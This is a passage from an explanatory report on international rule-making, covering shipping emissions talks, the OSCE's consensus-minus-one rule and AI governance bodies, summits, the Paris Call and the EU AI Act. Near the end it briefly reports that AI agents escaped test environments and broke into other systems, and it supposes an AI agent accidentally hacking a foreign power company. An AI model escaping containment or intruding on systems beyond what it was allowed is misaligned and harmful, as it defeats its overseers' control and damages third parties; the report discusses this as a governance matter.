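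The committee instead agreed on the outline of a weaker package, which governments will discuss in April 2027. The new rules would take effect in 2029 and apply to ships from 2030, two years later than first planned. The original framework had two sets of emissions limits, with different charges for missing each. The outline starts with one set and leaves open when a second would begin. It also includes an option, based on an idea from Saudi Arabia, Iraq and others, that would let owners who miss their targets invest in cleaner shipping instead of paying into the fund. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) points out that these owners could then earn a return for missing their targets. Tonga fears the outline only puts off the main disputes until the next meeting.

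Disagreement did more than the voting rule to stop this framework. Under strict consensus, its opponents could have blocked even the draft in April 2025. Voting removed each state's veto, but a large enough group could still delay adoption. The United States could also pressure governments whose votes it needed. By December 2026 the majority was weakening the text to win over the objectors, much as members of consensus bodies do.

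### Consensus minus one

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) has 57 members, including Russia and the United States, and normally decides by consensus. In Prague in January 1992, its members agreed that they could act without the consent of a state responsible for "clear, gross and uncorrected" violations of its commitments on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Diplomats call this consensus minus one. It allows only political steps outside that state's territory.

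The members used the rule that year to suspend Yugoslavia over the war in Bosnia, and it did not return until 2000. They did not use it against Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The rule removes only the offender's veto, so Russia's ally Belarus could have blocked a suspension. Russia also blocked Estonia from chairing the organisation in 2024, so the members agreed on Malta instead.

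A rule of this kind works best against an isolated government, and it suits misconduct better than ordinary disagreement. Pakistan breaks no commitment when it refuses talks on fissile material, and neither does India when it blocks the addition of an investment agreement to WTO law.

### Why states accept these rules for annexes

Governments can accept being outvoted more easily when they know how much they might lose. A party to the Montreal Protocol has already agreed to restrict a chemical, so an adjustment can change only how much it must cut and how soon. A state that joins the chemical weapons treaty has given up all such weapons, so listing another chemical mainly adds paperwork and inspections. In Buchanan and Tullock's terms, the external costs are small and unanimity would only add decision costs. The possible losses are much larger for a new core duty, such as giving up a weapon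 or paying for emissions.

The line between the two is open to dispute. A number in an annex can determine whether a company may sell its main product, as with the 34-qubit limit on quantum computers. Governments that expect to lose a vote therefore have good reason to argue that the subject is too important for the simpler procedure, as Russia did over naming attackers and the United States did over shipping emissions.

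States usually accept these procedures when they join a treaty, before they know which later changes they will dislike. Adding one later is harder because the states that would lose a veto must normally agree to give it up. The OSCE's members adopted consensus minus one by consensus soon after the Cold War ended, when none of them expected to be its target. Wassenaar's members would need Russia's agreement to start updating their control lists by vote. Governments avoided this problem with ship safety rules in 1974 by writing a new convention to replace the old one, but that worked only because the main shipping nations chose to join it.

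## Panels, summits and coalitions for artificial intelligence

The parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten their limits by vote because they already have a treaty. No worldwide treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) exists. Governments have instead created expert panels, summits, a network of testing institutes and one regional convention, and asked companies for voluntary promises.

### How fast AI gets cheaper and spreads

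Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the technology, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark (a standard test of ability) falls about 13-fold a year. Adding an item to the Wassenaar list can take three years. At Epoch AI's estimated rate, the cost would fall about 2,200-fold in that time, for example from $1 million to about $455.

The rate may not hold for three years, and it depends heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one team that found prices falling between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Another team found that prices fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test but only 3.23-fold on a second. Over three years, the last two rates would compound to about 14,700-fold and 34-fold. Companies may also have cut prices to win customers, which they cannot keep doing indefinitely. A benchmark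 score is also a poor measure of danger, since a cheap model that answers science questions well may still be little help to someone building a weapon.

Developing the strongest models is getting more expensive. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Few companies can afford to compete at that level, but the capabilities they develop soon become cheap for everyone else.

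Much of this spread happens through open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Since January 2026, the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's general index. The gap seems somewhat larger for hacking. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months, and the best open-weight model at hacking came from the Chinese company Z.ai. Britain's AI institute estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train a model on public test questions, even by accident, so the gap on private tests may be the better guide.

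A safety rule that covers only closed models would therefore work for perhaps four to ten months before people could download a comparable open model. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, and no government can recall a file once others have copied it. The delay is still useful, because software companies can use six months to fix flaws that a new model can find. But few of the bodies in the earlier cases could agree on anything in six months.

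### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

UN members decided in September 2024 to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They took eleven months to agree on the terms, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote in *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), and almost six more to appoint the panel.

The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. Two of them are co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The panel reviews existing research and writes one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year for the Dialogue, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. The UN General Assembly also allowed it to issue briefs on particular subjects when it considers them necessary, so it can give a warning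 before the annual report. The remit of both bodies excludes military AI, as did the July 2025 draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025).

Three UN agencies and offices reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. He recommended 40, and the General Assembly had to approve the list. On 12 February 2026 the United States demanded a recorded vote, calling the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to two, with only Paraguay joining the United States and with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. American allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel, Newsday reported. Ukraine also supported the panel but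 objected to Russia's nominee over reported links to a state-owned bank.

Under a consensus rule, the United States could have stopped the panel that day, much as a few governments have held up the scientific committee planned under the Biological Weapons Convention. Britain asked the panel's members to agree among themselves on a procedure for handling differences of opinion, and to publish it. Governments in the biological weapons talks are still divided over how to handle such differences.

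The American objection did not keep American scientists away, since IISD lists two nominees from the United States. It could have a greater effect on the panel's access to evidence, because most of the strongest models belong to American companies and the panel has no power to demand their test results.

The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. Any UN member can take part. The co-chairs summarise the discussion in their own words, so no government can block the summary, though governments don't have to act on it. After the second meeting, in New York in 2027, the co-chairs are supposed to seek "common understandings" among governments. Governments that object will have more influence then, because diplomats normally agree on a shared text by consensus.

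### Reports, summits and one regional treaty

A separate group of scientists writes the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the group. About 30 governments name advisers who comment on drafts, but the writers decide on the content. The writers published the second full edition in February 2026 although the United States declined to back it. The report covers much the same questions as the UN panel's work, so governments now have two sets of scientific advice on AI, though most countries have no adviser on this report.

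The only binding agreement is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. Russia had left the Council and China never belonged to it, so neither could obstruct the text. The United States was not a member, but it took part in the negotiations and wanted the convention to cover only public authorities. As a compromise, the convention requires parties to make their public bodies respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI, but lets each party choose whether to apply the same obligations to private companies or to deal with them by "other appropriate measures". Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security, and it does not cover defence.

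The convention takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council members. The United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and the European Union have all signed, but signing alone does not oblige them to apply it. Every party must accept any amendment, so a single one could block an update even as the technology changes quickly. The convention contains mostly general principles, which need revising less often than technical limits would but give companies less guidance on what they must do.

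At the summits, each government decides whether to endorse the host's declaration. The United States and China both signed at Bletchley Park. In Paris in February 2025, 58 countries, including China and India, signed a declaration on open and ethical AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025), but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance told delegates that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Britain instead objected that the text was too vague about global governance and national security. A year later in New Delhi, the hosts regained American support with a declaration that required little of its signatories. It mostly concerned wider access to AI and relied on voluntary projects, and almost 90 countries and organisations endorsed it, including China.

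In November 2024, Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States formed a network of national AI institutes. They have since renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from the original name. Members share testing methods and choose which joint exercises to take part in.

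The G7, a group of seven large democracies, wrote a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in 2023. Since February 2025, companies have been able to report how they follow the code by answering a questionnaire that the OECD publishes. About 20 companies and other organisations filed reports in the first round, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. The reports are the organisations' own accounts of their practices, and nobody checks them.

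| Arrangement | Who takes part | Can one government stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly | No; the Assembly can vote |
| Global Dialogue | All UN members | Not the summary; probably any agreed text |
| International AI Safety Report | Over 100 experts, with advisers from about 30 governments | No; the writers decide |
| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify it | A party can block amendments |
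| AI summits | Governments the host invites | No, but it can refuse to sign |
| Network of AI institutes | Ten founding members | It can keep out of a joint test |
| G7 reporting framework | Companies that volunteer | It cannot stop a company from reporting |

Almost all of these arrangements can continue over an objection, unlike most of the bodies in the earlier cases, largely because they require nothing of the objector. No single government could veto the start of UN treaty negotiations either, since the General Assembly could begin them by majority vote, as it did for the nuclear weapons ban. Disagreement among the main AI powers, above all American opposition to UN rules, is therefore a bigger obstacle to a global treaty than any voting rule.

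### The Paris Call of November 2026

On 21 September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission published a joint appeal (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). They wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crossed a dangerous threshold. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a 21st country had joined by the next day. The signatories included Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, but not the United States or China.

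Seven weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, in Paris and by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which has no formal link to the 2018 Paris Call on cyberspace. Six governments signed on 9 November: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The declaration remained open to other signatories. By the next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, but only nine companies, omitting the Japanese firm Sakana AI.

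Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China did not sign the Paris Call. But the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Signatories promise to build a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, publish non-sensitive results in a standard format, and share information about serious incidents. Developers also promise to disclose known risks and to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Being able to shut models down at these stages matters because an AI system can do damage before its release. Governments commit to confidential channels for whistleblowers.

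None of these promises has a deadline, and the signatories did not agree on a common limit for acceptable risk. Developers will support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", a much weaker commitment than the mandatory testing that leaders wanted in September. Companies were now among the signatories, so their consent mattered too. The signatories commit to sharing information and to early warning systems for incidents, but they only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing reporting arrangements and exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacked enforcement power.

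The signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, which adds little in a country without such standards. The published versions also differ slightly. The French text, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch government's text include "verification" among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian version omits the word from that passage.

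The Paris Call nonetheless reached American companies without needing Washington's agreement, which a treaty among states could not have done. OpenAI and Anthropic make some of the world's strongest models. But Google is their closest rival and could gain customers if safety work slowed them down. No Chinese developer signed, so the coalition also leaves out the makers of most leading open-weight models. Britain wants to take the subject to the G20 group of large economies in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). The G20 includes both the United States and China, but it works by consensus.

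### Washington, Beijing and the UN deadline

The United States and China have held their own talks. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

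Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), Trump said afterwards that both countries needed "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account called for AI to remain "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Without an agreed text, other governments can't tell what either side has promised, and the two sides may have understood the agreement differently.

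An incident channel could be useful even if the United States and China never agree on limits for AI models. If an AI agent from one country accidentally broke into a power company in the other, officials could use the channel to explain the accident before the victim's government treated it as an attack. Both governments benefit from avoiding that mistake, so neither has to make a concession. A limit on the capability of their models would be much harder to agree on, because each government would need to know that the other was complying.

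On 23 November, at a special summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked UN members to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, covering all countries and backed by independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). He suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

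A year is very short by UN standards, since members took almost that long just to agree on the terms of an advisory panel. Guterres also cannot make them negotiate. American policy has gone the other way, and in September Trump had several chief executives sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation (*UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, The Brussels Times, 2026).

The Barbados summit also revealed different priorities. In their final appeal, participants asked governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI in poorer countries, and they proposed regional pools of the processors that AI needs. Prime Minister Mia Mottley wanted every country to have the chance to build, test and use AI on its own terms. A government that can't afford the computing power to run a model has little use for a framework that only restricts the strongest ones, so an agreement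 will probably need to include some help with access to gain wide support. The Montreal Protocol's fund for developing countries is a precedent for such a bargain.

### What the soft rules have changed

Companies have kept some of their promises. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish policies on severe risks, including the point at which they would stop developing a model, and four more joined later. By December 2025 METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, had found such policies from twelve companies. It had found none from Z.ai, which signed in Seoul under its former name, Zhipu AI, and by October 2026 led developers of open-weight models in cyber capabilities.

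Publishing a policy is also easier than following it under pressure. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro several weeks before publishing a report on the model's safety tests. Sixty British members of parliament called this a breach of the Seoul commitments, but Google said it had kept them. The signatories had not appointed anyone to decide who was right. The American company xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for a final policy and published one that August.

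Joint tests have produced more practical results. In 2025 members of the institute network tested two models in ten languages and found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. A company testing only in English would have missed this. The same year the American institute found two security flaws in an OpenAI agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. But the institutes depend on companies for early access, so a developer that expects embarrassing results can refuse.

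The influence of expert advice on law is harder to trace. Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, also led one of the groups that drafted the European Union's code of practice for advanced models. His work on both gave the scientists' findings a route into the code, but the EU had decided to regulate these models before the report existed. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Its law makes part of what companies promised in Seoul mandatory in the state where many of them have their headquarters. The earlier promise probably made the law easier to pass, since companies could hardly object to publishing documents they had already agreed to write.

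The EU has gone furthest in regulating foreign companies. Its AI Act covers any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate such models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and broken into other systems. Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such tests, so the cases could show the limits of the EU's power over foreign laboratories.

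No single government could have vetoed the EU's AI Act, because member states adopt such laws by qualified majority. Foreign companies comply because they want European customers. But a developer can avoid the Act by keeping a model out of the EU, in which case the Act would not protect people elsewhere. Enforcing the Act against someone who downloads an open-weight model and removes its safeguards would also be far harder than fining a large company.

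### Whether to begin with a treaty

Campaigners for binding rules argue that competing companies can't be expected to stop voluntarily, because a company that pauses alone loses its customers to the others. In July 2026, more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders warned that they might be close to automating AI research and losing control of its pace, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* reports that more than 60 civil society groups and experts want a global moratorium on the most advanced models.

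In September 2025 another campaign asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that no developer may cross (Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025)). More than 200 people signed at first, including ten Nobel Prize winners and senior staff at the leading AI companies. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* warned at the time that the signatories would struggle to turn words into action. The campaign now has over 300 prominent supporters, but governments had reached no such agreement with less than four weeks left before the deadline. After world leaders called for coordination at the UN in September 2026, Aguirre's *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026) welcomed the speeches but said the situation required practical solutions.

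A treaty adopted over American and Chinese objections would leave most of the leading developers free to continue, much as the nuclear ban left every warhead in place. Governments would also have to verify compliance. Inspectors could find the data centres needed to train the largest models, but a finished model is a file that anyone can copy. Supporters of a treaty can answer that a technology should be restricted before many countries have it, and that falling prices every year increase the number of governments and companies that must comply.

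Others would start with the states that matter most. Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison argued in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023) that the United States and China should begin talks while they were the only AI superpowers. The argument is stronger because the largest models are expensive and few countries control advanced chips. Two governments can also negotiate in private and share secrets that neither would reveal to 193 UN members.

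A small group of rivals still has much of the veto problem that a coalition of like-minded states avoids, because when two states must both agree, either can block the agreement. Countries outside the group would also have to live with rules they did not help write. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China at the UN in February, asked for a fair role in shaping AI governance. A closed arrangement could also become outdated quickly, because developers elsewhere need only catch up with today's models. Epoch AI found that the best models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. The two governments could slow developers elsewhere by persuading their own companies not to publish the most dangerous models, but that would be a much larger step than anything they have announced.

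Supporters of layered soft rules doubt that a single agreement is possible, or even desirable, yet. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a group advising Guterres recommended the scientific panel and the regular dialogue but decided against proposing a new international AI agency at that stage. Keohane and Victor's case for several narrower agreements fits this view, since governments don't yet know which AI risks will be most serious. OpenAI's quick repair of its agent is a modest example of what cooperation can achieve without a treaty.

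Soft rules depend on the goodwill of the companies they are meant to restrain. Google faced no penalty when it published its safety report late, and a company close to a valuable breakthrough would have a much stronger reason to break its commitments. National law can partly address this problem, because a country can require tests for the models sold in its market without waiting for a treaty. A limit on how powerful models may become is more like a limit on weapons, because a country that observes it alone falls behind. Governments that want such a limit will need the United States and China to accept it, whatever voting rule they use.
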